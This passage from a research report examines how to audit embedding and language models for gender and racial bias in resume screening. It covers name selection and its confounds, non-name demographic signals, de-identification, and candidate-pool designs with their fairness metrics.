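| E5 (large) | 560 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 38.50 |
| E5 (base) | 278 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 37.69 |
| E5 (small) | 118 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 36.25 |

Model size is a poor guide to these scores. The smallest model, with 33 million parameters, scored slightly higher than BGE-M3, which has 17 times as many. The scores cover profiles from all 134 occupations, so they partly measure how well a model finds the right occupation. An audit like Wilson and Caliskan's needs a test within a single occupation, which an evaluator could run by recalculating NDCG for that occupation, since every pair has a label.

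For the bias test, the researchers made counterfactual twins of 669 profiles. A twin differs only in grammatical gender, so that in French a "consultant expérimenté" becomes a "consultante expérimentée". They ranked each version in turn against the same unchanged competitors and calculated three measures. Overlap takes the cases in which at least one version reached the top ten and gives the share in which both did. Direction runs from −1, if every difference favours the masculine version, to +1, if every difference favours the feminine one. Shift is the average number of places between the two versions. These are the results for project briefs. Each cell gives French, Spanish and German, in that order:

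| Model | Overlap | Direction | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed v2 (large) | 0.74, 0.53, 0.73 | −0.04, 0.12, −0.10 | 114, 121, 113 |
| PPLX Embed | 0.54, 0.46, 0.73 | −0.24, −0.11, −0.03 | 122, 109, 97 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.83, 0.80, 0.72 | −0.22, −0.21, −0.46 | 106, 80, 123 |
| Arctic Embed (large) | 0.67, 0.72, 0.78 | 0.03, 0.40, 0.03 | 109, 102, 113 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.74 | −0.82, −0.78, −0.70 | 198, 205, 168 |
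| Arctic Embed (medium) | 0.62, 0.73, 0.84 | −0.03, 0.25, 0.26 | 162, 166, 142 |
| Arctic Embed (small) | 0.75, 1.00, 0.79 | −0.15, 0.02, −0.21 | 127, 100, 141 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.59, 0.64, 0.61 | −0.36, −0.29, −0.53 | 152, 163, 176 |
| E5 (large) | 0.14, 0.41, 0.50 | −0.96, −0.90, −0.87 | 431, 341, 296 |
| E5 (base) | 0.20, 0.41, 0.25 | −0.99, −0.98, −0.97 | 525, 471, 442 |
| E5 (small) | 0.00, 0.33, 0.00 | −0.93, −0.97, −0.97 | 310, 369, 457 |

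The E5 models consistently ranked the masculine version higher, often by hundreds of places. Most of these shifts happened far below the ranks a recruiter would read, but the low overlaps show that the top ten changed too. Arctic Embed v2 produced the best rankings and showed almost no overall bias toward either gender. The two versions of a French profile were still 114 places apart on average, but the advantages and disadvantages cancelled out across candidates.

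With short searches, E5 (base) still strongly favoured masculine versions, with directions of −0.95 in French and Spanish and −0.80 in German. The large first-generation Arctic model favoured feminine versions in all three languages, with directions of 0.25 to 0.45. Qwen3 slightly favoured feminine versions in French and Spanish for short searches and masculine ones for briefs. Which versions a model favours can therefore depend on how the client writes the query.

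In English and Dutch, every model had an overlap of 1.00 and an average shift of less than one place. This doesn't show that the models are fair in English, because the English twins differ by only a few pronouns and have the same names. English rankings can move a good deal when the change carries more information about gender. The TalentCLEF competition also changed names and job titles, and compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and gives the top ranks the most weight. In English, Gasco and colleagues report scores from 0.993 for the most stable system down to 0.758, with 0.792 for the organisers' baseline.

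### Which embedding model to test

An audit is most useful if it covers models that employers might use. The TalentCLEF entries give some idea of what developers were choosing in 2026. Several teams used BGE-M3, JobBERT-v3 (which was trained on job-market text) or multilingual versions of E5. The winning team combined several larger models, including KaLM-12B, Nemotron-8B and Google's gemini-embedding-001. ManpowerGroup tested EmbeddingGemma as a replacement for the older MPNet. The TalentCLEF teams don't name any of the three models in the 2024 audit. Nine of the twelve teams also used a second model to reorder the first results, so an audit of the embeddings covers only part of such a system.

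A general leaderboard is a limited guide to choosing a model. In the Malt results, the correlation between MTEB score and NDCG@10 is about 0.72 for briefs but only 0.22 for short searches. On long queries, the MTEB score helps separate newer models from older ones, but it helps much less in choosing among the good ones. Arctic Embed v2 beat PPLX Embed by 0.07 on briefs despite scoring seven points lower on MTEB.

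Results also vary between tasks within recruitment. De Lange, Deniz and colleagues (2026), in *WorkRB*, compared a small Qwen3 embedding model with JobBERT-v3, using average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3 was better at ranking candidates, by 50.4 to 43.4, but worse at matching job titles to standard occupations, by 12.5 to 25.6. (The candidate tasks also use 4,019 profiles and two sets of 200 queries, so they are probably the Malt data and not independent evidence.)

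The same Qwen3 model that reached an NDCG@10 of 0.65 on Malt's briefs reached only 0.059 on PJB. Wang and colleagues' model, which is the same size but trained on recruitment data, reached 0.207. Every model scores lower on PJB because it has about 50 times as many documents and very few labelled matches. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same test set, and Qwen3's drop doesn't measure how much worse it is at reading Chinese resumes.

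Training on job data can affect ranking quality more than the choice of model. In *ConFit v2*, training the model E5-base on resumes and jobs raised its NDCG@100 on one recruiter's data from 0.23 to 0.48. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, one of the commercial models that Seshadri and colleagues audited, scored 0.40 without such training. Auditing a downloaded model may therefore reveal little about the version that a recruitment company has adapted.

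A model that gives higher similarity scores isn't necessarily better. At ManpowerGroup, the average match score was 59.3 for MPNet and 52.7 for EmbeddingGemma. But GPT-4.1, judging the candidates without knowing which model had found them, scored 78% of MPNet's and 88% of EmbeddingGemma's above 60 out of 100. Training EmbeddingGemma on job data raised its average match score to 73.5, but the share of its candidates that GPT-4.1 scored above 60 barely changed, at 88.6%. Each model has its own scale, so an evaluator comparing several models should use ranks and selection rates, and test each model's ranking against the same labels.

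## Signalling race and gender in a resume

A name audit changes only the name at the top of a resume. The result depends on which names the evaluator chooses and on everything the model associates with those names besides race and gender.

### Choosing the names

One way to find suitable names is to ask people which race they associate with each name. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published ratings of the perceived race of 1,000 American first names, and Wilson and Caliskan took their names from this database. They measured a name's distinctiveness as the difference between its ratings, on a scale from one to five, for the two racial groups that people thought most likely. On their list of Black men's names, Tyrone scores 1.72 and Jackson only 0.67. The database had fewer names for Black men than for any other group, so Wilson and Caliskan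 started with the 20 most distinctive of these, then chose names for the other groups according to how often each name appears in text.

Names can also be chosen from public records. *Bias in the Tails* uses 320 first names from mortgage data and the voter files of six Southern states, excluding rare names and those for which less than 90% of holders belonged to one racial group. Records show who has a name, but for a human employer it matters more who people think has it, which is what ratings measure. A language model has only the texts in which the name appeared, so both methods only approximate what the name signals to it. Gao and colleagues reused the name lists from the experiment with 108 large companies, which makes it easier to compare a model with those employers.

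Wilson and Caliskan's audit uses the racially neutral surname Williams, so only the first name signals race. A surname could strengthen that signal, but few American surnames are distinctively Black. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, counted a surname as White only if at least 90% of its bearers were White, but counted one as Black if at least 45% were Black. In contrast to Wilson and Caliskan's audit, *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) draws first names according to gender and age, and surnames according to race, so only the surname distinguishes a Black applicant's name from a White applicant's.

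With 20 names per group, one odd name accounts for 5% of the group's versions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used between 670 and 1,452 full names per group, each on at most 12 resumes. This makes it much less likely that the effect of a few odd names will be mistaken for an effect of race.

### What else a name carries

People infer social class from names. Crabtree and colleagues asked 11,530 people in five surveys about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents associated White and Asian names with the most education and income, followed by Black names and then Hispanic names. In one survey that also stated the person's education, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, although the gap was much smaller if the person had an Ivy League degree. The education section of a resume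 therefore probably weakens the class signal without removing it.

Racially distinctive names may signal more than race, but not everyone thinks this is a serious problem. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola used an audit and detailed public records to test whether people respond to such names because of race or something else, and they supported using them. Johfre (2020), in *What Age Is in a Name?*, found that names were only weak signals of parents' education.

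The names were strong signals of age, however. The 830 participants in Johfre's survey guessed that an average Cayden was 16 and an average Deloris 66. Of the 228 names in the survey, Leroy was the only one that participants clearly associated with Black people and thought belonged to someone over 40. Ten of the Black women's names in Wilson and Caliskan's audit are in Johfre's results, and their average perceived age is about 30, compared with 43 for John. A model that favours John over Keisha could be responding to apparent seniority as well as to race and gender.

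Names can also signal religion and national origin. The audit's 20 names for Black men include Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which many readers would take as Muslim, and its names for Black women include Asha, Nisha and Chandra, which are also common in India. Keita and colleagues treat Arab applicants as a separate group, partly because field experiments have found discrimination against them. If resumes headed "Mohammad Williams" score badly, a comparison of Black and White names can't show whether race was the reason.

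Names can differ for a language model in ways they don't for a human reader. Before the model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, often keeping common names whole and breaking others into pieces. "Emily" might be one token and "Emilee" two. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran almost half a million first names from Florida's voter records through 12 tokenizers. Among the more common names with a clear racial association, 64.8% of White men's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of Black women's. Frequency and length explain part of the difference, but after adjusting for both, Nayeem and Rafiei found that the odds of being a single token were still 0.42 times as high for Black names as for White ones.

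The effect of splitting names into tokens is less clear. An and Rudinger (2023) found in *Nichelle and Nancy* that a name's demographic associations and its number of tokens each affected how models treated it. Nayeem and Rafiei compared whole names with split names from the same racial and gender group, matched on frequency and length. Partway through the models' processing, words for competence were slightly more accessible after whole names, but by the final stage they were more accessible after split names. Nayeem and Rafiei tested generative models, so their finding may not apply to embeddings.

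Spelling alone can also change a retrieval score. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) tested a search model that compares each word of a query with its closest match in a document. Swapping one name for another changed the score by 11.4% on average, and swaps involving invented strings of letters changed it by 13.7%. With only five pairs of each kind, these figures are too imprecise to rank. For the part of the score that comes from small query words such as "who" and "an", racial and gender labels explained about 11% of the variation between names, and letter sequences about 13%. Since groups differ in how their names are spelled, this comparison can't separate a reaction to the letters from a reaction to the group.

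### The name-frequency experiment

Wilson and Caliskan tested one of these confounds, rarity. The training data for Mistral-7B is secret, so they estimated how often each name appears in it by counting the name's appearances in DOLMA, a public collection of 3.1 trillion tokens. The 5.5-to-1 ratio in the main audit reflects census estimates that 75.5% of Americans are White and 13.6% are Black. For the second test, they kept the Black names and replaced the White names with ones about as frequent as the Black men's names.

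| White names used | White preferred | Black preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5.5 times as frequent | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| About equally frequent | 22.2% (6 tests) | 51.9% (14 tests) | 25.9% (7 tests) |

Both rows used the same resumes, jobs, models and Black names. Changing only the 40 White names turned a large majority for White names into a small majority for Black names.

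The argument for the 5.5 ratio is that real applicants' names are not matched for frequency. If White applicants tend to have names that are more common in text, and the model favours common names, then Black applicants lose interviews even if the model is not responding to race itself. An audit that removes differences in frequency would miss this harm.

The relative size of two populations does not determine how common their names are relative to each other. If White Americans were 5.5 times as numerous as Black Americans but also had 5.5 times as many different names, a typical White name would have as many bearers as a typical Black name. To find a realistic ratio, the evaluator would have to count the names of actual applicants.

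The argument for equal frequencies is that an experiment should change one thing at a time, and name frequency has distorted a measurement of bias before. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) examined an apparent anti-Black bias in word embeddings trained on social media posts from different American cities. These embeddings tend to place frequent words near positive ones and rare words near negative ones. Black names are rarer in posts from places where fewer Black people live, so the embeddings from those places appeared more biased, and name frequency accounted for the whole effect.

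Matching names by frequency creates its own problems, though, because White names as rare as Jermaine or Darnell are often unusual in other ways. Ten of the 20 replacement names for White men are pet forms, including Timmy, Scotty, Donny and Bennie, compared with about five on the original list. An applicant called Timmy Williams may seem less professional than one called Nicholas Williams. The women's replacements include Ethel and Mildred, which may suggest an older applicant. The second test therefore changes formality and apparent age as well as frequency.

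### What the published name lists contain

The counts also have a basic flaw, because they include every use of a word and many of the names have other meanings. Jackson appears 48.9 million times in DOLMA, and many of those appearances must refer to surnames, cities or a president. A White counterpart 5.5 times as frequent would need about 269 million appearances, which is presumably why the list includes May, a month and a very common verb, with 281 million. Hope, Grant, Amber and Lily are also ordinary words, and Kenya is a country. The equally frequent list has the same problem with Virginia and Daisy. It also classes Elmer as a White woman's name, although Elmer is usually a man's.

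Wilson and Caliskan also published how often each full name appears, and these counts give a very different picture. May is nine times as frequent as Sarah, but Sarah Williams is seven times as frequent as May Williams. The full-name counts run from 3 for Mohammad Williams to 643,330 for John Williams. (Even the second figure is a poor count of people, since one John Williams wrote the music for *Star Wars*.)

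The median of each list is less sensitive to these odd cases:

| List | Median first-name count | Median count with "Williams" |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 497,000 | 427 |
| Black men | 1,828,000 | 3,156 |
| White women, main audit | 10,097,000 | 6,137 |
| White men, main audit | 10,134,000 | 10,707 |
| White women, equal frequency | 1,832,000 | 1,827 |
| White men, equal frequency | 1,804,000 | 2,358 |

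Wilson and Caliskan describe the Black women's names as about as frequent as the Black men's, but by this measure the men's names are 3.7 times as frequent. In the main audit, White women's names were therefore about 20 times as frequent as Black women's, well above the intended 5.5. In the second test, White women's names were still 3.7 times as frequent as Black women's, so the test equalised frequencies only for men.

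Rarity alone is unlikely to explain these results. Black women's names are the rarest in the audit, yet they beat Black men's names in 18 tests and lost in four. White men's names are 5.5 times as frequent as Black men's and beat them in all 27 tests, but White women's names are 20 times as frequent as Black women's and beat them in only 13. Something else about the names must have mattered, possibly religion, age, spelling, a few unusual names, or the combination of race and gender.

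The reversal considerably weakens the 85.1% figure, which comes from comparing one set of White names with one set of Black names. Another reasonable-looking set produced the opposite majority. For the same reason, the second test doesn't show that the models prefer Black applicants either. Names still made a significant difference in most tests under both rules. To find out how much of that difference is due to race, an evaluator could use several lists of names per group at different frequencies, match the lists on perceived age and formality, and publish the results for each name. Readers could then see whether a name such as Mohammad or May is responsible for much of a gap.

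### How the rest of the resume dilutes a name

A name takes up only a few tokens of a full resume. The table gives the complete results of the test in which Wilson and Caliskan kept only the name and job title:

| Comparison | Text | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White v Black | Full resume | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| White v Black | Name and title | 62.9% (17) | 33.3% (9) | 3.8% (1) |
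| Male v female | Full resume | 51.9% (14) | 11.1% (3) | 37.0% (10) |
| Male v female | Name and title | 51.9% (14) | 33.3% (9) | 14.8% (4) |

With the shorter text, the gaps between selection rates were also larger. A simple model shows why. Suppose an embedding were just the average of one vector for each token. If a name has k tokens and the whole text has n, replacing name a with name b would change the embedding by

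change = (k/n) × (a − b)

where a and b are the average vectors of the two names' tokens. For a three-token name, k/n is 0.26% in a resume of 1,154 tokens and 37.5% in a text of eight tokens. Real models do not weight every token equally, and a name can affect how they process the words after it, so the actual dilution will differ.

Dilution should shrink a gap without changing its direction, so it can't explain why the race results shifted toward Black names. The effect of a name evidently depends on the text around it. An evaluator therefore has to use documents of the length that the employer's system will process, rather than measure bias on short profiles, where it is easiest to detect, and scale the result down for full resumes.

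### Signals other than names

Real resumes contain many other clues to who wrote them. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested how well such clues reveal gender, using 709,000 resumes sent to eight American IT firms. They paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills, then trained programs to guess each applicant's gender. They scored each program by the chance that it would correctly tell a randomly chosen woman's resume from a randomly chosen man's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

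A simple program that counted words scored 0.85 at predicting gender from complete resumes. Removing names, email addresses and web links reduced this to 0.78, and removing words such as "waitress" and "salesman" reduced it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well made almost no difference. A more advanced language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped resumes. Some of its most useful clues were obvious, such as "sergeant", "ballet" and Wellesley, a women's college. Others were ordinary verbs, with "overhauled" and "surpassed" pointing to men and "organized" and "volunteered" to women.

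Parasurama and Sedoc could delete more of these words, but eventually they were also deleting words that described qualifications. The gender score fell to 0.72 after they removed the 10,000 features most revealing of gender, and to 0.54 after they removed 40,000. A program trained to predict which applicants got a callback kept its accuracy until the gender score reached about 0.7, and then got worse. Changing the embeddings instead of deleting words is not an easy alternative. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* tested a training method that penalises a scoring model for retaining gender information. The method consistently made scores fairer on the original biographies, but its benefit varied between embedding models once the researchers removed explicit references to gender.

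Keita and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a name from the effect of wording. They added names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions to 2,484 resumes from Kaggle and asked five chat models to estimate each applicant's salary. The descriptions included "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men, depending on the model and on whether its assigned role was an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

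For 300 of the resumes, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns, and tested four models in each of the two roles. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The masculine name, title and pronouns raised it in four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. An audit that changes only names would have missed much of the difference. But Keita and colleagues chose the stereotyped wording themselves, so the size of its effect partly reflects how strong they made it.

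Clubs and affiliations can signal race. In a check on 504 of the same versions, four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the White applicants only 8% of the time, and usually answered that they couldn't tell. The White versions mentioned an alumni network and local volunteering, which give little indication of race. Comparing the White versions with the others therefore partly measures the effect of signalling any race at all.

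Affiliations can also be evidence of an applicant's abilities. Wilson and Caliskan cite a study in which ChatGPT ranked resumes with a disability-related award highest in only 25% of cases, even though an award would normally help. But if one version of a resume mentions a robotics club and another mentions a dance group, a preference for the first could reflect technical interest rather than demographic bias. Auditors can avoid this ambiguity by using names, which provide no evidence of skill.

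A resume can signal ethnicity and gender even without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 versions of 100 nameless resumes for jobs in Singapore by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with different groups. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, scoring about 0.97 out of 1, but languages did not help it identify gender, for which it scored 0.47. Adding activities raised the gender score to 0.77, and adding volunteering and hobbies raised it to 0.98.

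Across 18 models, the resume versions associated with Chinese and White applicants generally did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian applicants did worst. When Tan and colleagues changed only the language listed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models they tested. That result could reflect either ethnic bias or the perceived value of Mandarin at work, since a recruiter in Singapore might value it even though none of the jobs required a particular language.

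### De-identified resumes

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether deleting languages from a resume along with the name would be enough to prevent bias. They point out that Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so nobody had tested the other clues without them. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 base resumes for professional jobs in Sydney, all without names and with English as the only language.

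Chen and Xiao made 31 versions of each base resume, 620 in total. One version had no added clues. The other 30 mentioned community work, activities and interests associated with Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese Australians. Each group had three levels of clue, from explicit to subtle, with two separately written texts at each level. Chen and Xiao then prompted nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, to classify the applicant's background or mark it as impossible to determine.

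The models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time overall. Every model was right every time when the clues were explicit, but with the subtlest clues the success rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. An audit that used only explicit clues would not have shown this difference.

Recognising an applicant's group made little difference to how the models treated the applicant. When the models scored the resumes out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points. Most models recommended everyone for the shortlist, so no gap could appear there. The gap was larger when Chen and Xiao made the models choose between two versions of a resume. In one group comparison, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, which would clearly fail the four-fifths rule. But the models mostly chose whichever resume came first, and when they were allowed to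 declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time.

This means employers can't make a resume anonymous to a language model by removing names or languages. Removing names may still help, because a name is an unusually direct clue and deleting it removes no information about skills. The study provides little evidence that the remaining clues change decisions, but it tested only prompted screeners. Embedding-based screeners almost never produce tied scores, so even smaller differences could matter near the cutoff.

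Removing names also makes a name audit uninformative. If the employer deletes names before computing embeddings, all 80 versions of a resume become identical and the measured gap is zero, no matter how the system treats mentions of women's colleges or community groups. Evaluators have to vary those other clues instead, and should include subtle ones, because few real applicants describe their background as plainly as the explicit versions did.

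## Forming the candidate pool and counting who is selected

Once every version has a score, the evaluator decides which versions compete in the same candidate pool. This choice determines which biases the audit can detect, because the same scores can produce a large gap between groups in one pool and none in another.

### Three kinds of pool

In a mixed pool, all versions of all the base resumes compete for the same places. Wilson and Caliskan used one with equal numbers of versions from each group. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used a much smaller one to test whether models prefer their own writing. Each run used two resumes for each of five candidates, one with a summary written by a person and one with a summary written by the model. The model then chose four of the ten resumes for interviews. An unbiased model would choose two of each kind on average.

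In single replacement, the pool contains one copy of each resume. The evaluator changes the group signal on one resume, scores it again, and ranks it against the other resumes' original scores. The evaluator then restores the original resume and repeats the process with the next one. Seshadri and colleagues used this design alongside a mixed pool, and Jouanneau and colleagues used it for their gendered twins. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) applied it to pools of 41 to 65 resumes from the same occupation.

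In separate ranking, each group's versions form their own pool. For example, one pool contains the candidates with women's names, and another contains the same candidates with men's names. The evaluator compares each candidate's rank in the two pools. The staffing company ManpowerGroup used this design in an audit it published in August 2026.

### The same scores in each pool

Suppose five base resumes score 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76 for a job when they carry names from group A. Each scores 0.015 lower with a name from group B. The employer interviews the top 40%.

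The mixed pool contains ten versions, so there are four places:

| Rank | Resume | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resume 1 | A | 0.800 |
| 2 | Resume 2 | A | 0.790 |
| 3 | Resume 1 | B | 0.785 |
| 4 | Resume 3 | A | 0.780 |
| 5 | Resume 2 | B | 0.775 |
| 6 | Resume 4 | A | 0.770 |
| 7 | Resume 3 | B | 0.765 |
| 8 | Resume 5 | A | 0.760 |
| 9 | Resume 4 | B | 0.755 |
| 10 | Resume 5 | B | 0.745 |

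Group A gets three interviews and group B gets one. Without the name effect, both versions of resumes 1 and 2 would get interviews, two for each group. Instead, the group B version of resume 2 loses its place to the group A version of resume 3, which is a weaker resume.

For single replacement, the evaluator starts with the five group A versions, of which the top two get interviews. Giving each of those two a group B name in turn excludes one of them. Resume 1 drops to 0.785 and second place, so it still gets an interview. Resume 2 drops to 0.775, falls behind resume 3 and loses its interview.

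With separate ranking, resumes 1 and 2 come first and second in both pools. Every candidate has the same rank under either name, so the evaluator finds no difference.

### Counting places

The basic measure in a mixed pool is each group's selection rate:

selection rate = group's versions above the cutoff / group's versions in the pool

In the example, the rates are 3/5 = 60% for group A and 1/5 = 20% for group B. The impact ratio compares them:

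impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Here it is 20/60 = 0.33, far below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) uses as its threshold. (The rule was never a legal test of discrimination, and the National Law Review reports that the US employment regulator plans to rescind parts of the guidelines that contain it.)

The impact ratio measures the size of a gap but not the strength of the evidence for it. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but one had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the four-fifths rule because it hired too few men rather than too few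 women.

Impact ratios in real hiring also depend on who applies. Raghavan and Kim note that special recruitment efforts can change the ratio by bringing in more applicants from a disadvantaged group. In a balanced mixed pool, every group has the same qualifications, so differences in who applies cannot affect the ratio. However, such a pool doesn't resemble any employer's actual applicants.

Non-uniformity, the name Seshadri and colleagues gave to Wilson and Caliskan's approach, measures how often the split between groups is too uneven to put down to chance:

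non-uniformity = rankings with a significantly uneven split / rankings tested

For the three-to-one split, the chi-square test gives 1²/2 + 1²/2 = 1, well below the significance threshold of 3.84, and four places are too few for a reliable test anyway. If the evaluator combined four job descriptions that each produced this split, the result would be 12 to 4, and the statistic would be 4²/8 + 4²/8 = 4, which is significant. The impact ratio would still be 0.33. The test doesn't show which group was ahead, so the evaluator has to report that separately.

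### Measuring who moves

Single replacement calls for measures that follow each candidate. Exclusion is the share of successful candidates who lose their place when the group signal changes:

exclusion = top-n resumes that rank below n after the change / n

In the example, exclusion is 1/2 = 50%. This is the most direct measure of how much a different name would hurt an applicant's chances, and Seshadri and colleagues consider it more closely tied to the fair allocation of opportunities than non-uniformity. The two measures can rank models differently. Of the four commercial models they tested, one did best on non-uniformity and another did best on exclusion.

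The exclusion rate depends on the direction of the change. If the example had started with five group B versions and replaced them one at a time with group A versions, every score would have gone up and nobody in the top two would have dropped out. Exclusion would be 0% in this direction and 50% in the other. An evaluator who published only the average, 25%, would lose the evidence of which group is worse off.

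Exclusion also ignores everyone below the cutoff. Mean absolute rank change includes the whole pool:

mean absolute rank change = (1/N) Σ |rᵢ′ − rᵢ|

Here rᵢ is candidate i's original rank, rᵢ′ is the rank after the change, and N is the number of candidates. In the example, resumes 1 to 4 each fall one place and resume 5 is already last, so the average is 4/5 = 0.8 places. This average measures how unstable the ranking is, but it cannot distinguish a model that pushes one group down from a model that shuffles candidates at random, because the formula drops the sign of each change.

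Ul Haq and colleagues average the signed changes in rank, so moves up and down cancel out. Because they start from resumes without names, each change includes the effect of adding any name at all. For JEV, a model that outputs probabilities for fixed answers instead of generating text, adding a White name moved a resume down 0.24 places on average, and adding an Asian name moved it down 0.38. Only the difference of 0.14 places could be due to ethnicity, so an evaluator needs to compare the two averages.

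Tied scores need a rule too. Seshadri and colleagues define a resume's rank as the number of resumes with higher scores, plus one, so two resumes tied for fifth both count as in the top five. When Ul Haq and colleagues measured the stability of their shortlists, they counted each resume in such a tie as half selected. The choice matters mostly for chat models that score candidates in round numbers.

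### Counting attention

All the measures based on a cutoff treat first place and last place on the shortlist as equal, but a recruiter may read the top few resumes much more carefully than the rest. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) warns that, for this reason, tiny differences in scores can become large differences in visibility. Exposure takes this into account by giving each rank a weight, v(r). In *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019), the weight is the share of users who examine that position. A group's exposure is the average weight of its members:

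exposure = (1/N_g) Σ v(r)

where N_g is the number of versions in the group and the sum runs over their ranks. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) then divides the lowest group's average by the highest group's, which works for any number of groups.

Evaluators rarely know how recruiters' attention falls with rank, so they have to assume a curve. A common choice is v(r) = 1/log₂(r + 1), the discount used in NDCG. In the example's mixed pool, it gives average exposures of 0.55 for group A and 0.36 for group B, a ratio of 0.66. If attention instead halves with each place, the ratio is 0.20. Measuring exposure removes the need to choose a cutoff, but the choice of attention curve affects the result just as much.

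The table collects the results for the example. A dash marks a measure that doesn't apply to that design.

| Measure | Mixed pool | Single replacement | Separate ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places for A v B | 3 v 1 | – | 2 v 2 |
| Impact ratio | 0.33 | – | 1.00 |
| Exposure ratio (logarithmic) | 0.66 | – | 1.00 |
| Exclusion | – | 50% | 0% |
| Mean absolute rank change | – | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average score difference | −0.015 | −0.015 | −0.015 |

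### What the cutoff does

A more generous employer would appear less biased in the example, although the model and the scores are the same:

| Cutoff | Mixed pool, A v B | Impact ratio | Exclusion in single replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 2 v 0 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Top 40% | 3 v 1 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Top 60% | 4 v 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Top 80% | 5 v 3 | 0.60 | 25% |

Group A leads by two places in every row, so the ratio rises only because both groups have more places. The rise isn't steady, since at 50% the split is 3 v 2 and the ratio is 0.67, higher than at 60%. The mixed pool passes the four-fifths rule only when nine or all ten versions get interviews. An evaluator should therefore report the ratio at several cutoffs, including the employer's own, and choose them before seeing the results.

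Non-uniformity tends to rise with a looser cutoff, because the significance test has more selections to analyze. Seshadri and colleagues found higher non-uniformity at 10% than at 5% in all four models, and lower exclusion as the shortlist grew. A looser cutoff therefore makes the models look worse on non-uniformity but better on exclusion.

Whichever measure the evaluator uses, distance from the cutoff matters. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tested this on US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application. One way to flag biased decisions was to calculate how much of each score's explanation came from protected characteristics such as sex and race. This did worse than guessing at finding the decisions that those characteristics had changed. It scored 0.265 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, because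 it ignored how far each case was from the threshold. The size of the change in score when the characteristics were set to those of the advantaged group did far better, at 0.963. (Some of this success is built in, since the same change in score determines which decisions flip.)

Barach's system accepts every candidate whose score reaches a fixed threshold, so the number selected can vary. The choice of pool doesn't affect who is selected, because no candidate's result depends on anyone else's. In the example, a threshold of 0.78 would select three group A versions and one group B version even if the evaluator put the groups in separate pools.

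### Eighty copies of the same teacher

For each teaching job, Wilson and Caliskan selected 160 of the 1,600 resume versions in their mixed pool. Each base resume had 80 versions, so the selection had exactly enough places for every version of two resumes, which affects how to read their results.

If the base resumes' scores are far enough apart that no name can lift a resume past the one above it, the 160 places go to all 80 versions of the best teacher's resume and all 80 of the second-best. Half of these versions have White names and half have Black names, so the impact ratio is 1 even if the model always prefers White names.

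Suppose the second-best and third-best resumes are equally good. The best resume still takes 80 places, 40 for each race. The other two have 160 versions competing for the remaining 80 places, and if the model always prefers White names, all 80 go to White names. The final split is 120 to 40, an impact ratio of 0.33. The model's preference for White names is the same as before, and the result differs only because the two resumes at the cutoff are now closer in quality.

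For the other eight occupations, 10% of the versions doesn't correspond to a whole number of resumes, so the cutoff falls among the versions of one resume. The next table again assumes that versions of different resumes never overlap, and that the model ranks every White version of a resume above every Black version, even if only by a tiny margin. The counts of base resumes come from Wilson and Caliskan, and the other figures are calculated from those counts.

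| Occupation | Base resumes | Places per job | Resumes selected in full | Places left over | White v Black | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary school teachers | 20 | 160 | 2 | 0 | 80 v 80 | 1.00 |
| Human resources workers | 22 | 176 | 2 | 16 | 96 v 80 | 0.83 |
| Miscellaneous engineers | 28 | 224 | 2 | 64 | 120 v 104 | 0.87 |
| Chief executives | 49 | 392 | 4 | 72 | 200 v 192 | 0.96 |
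| Marketing and sales managers | 51 | 408 | 5 | 8 | 208 v 200 | 0.96 |
| Miscellaneous sales workers | 52 | 416 | 5 | 16 | 216 v 200 | 0.93 |
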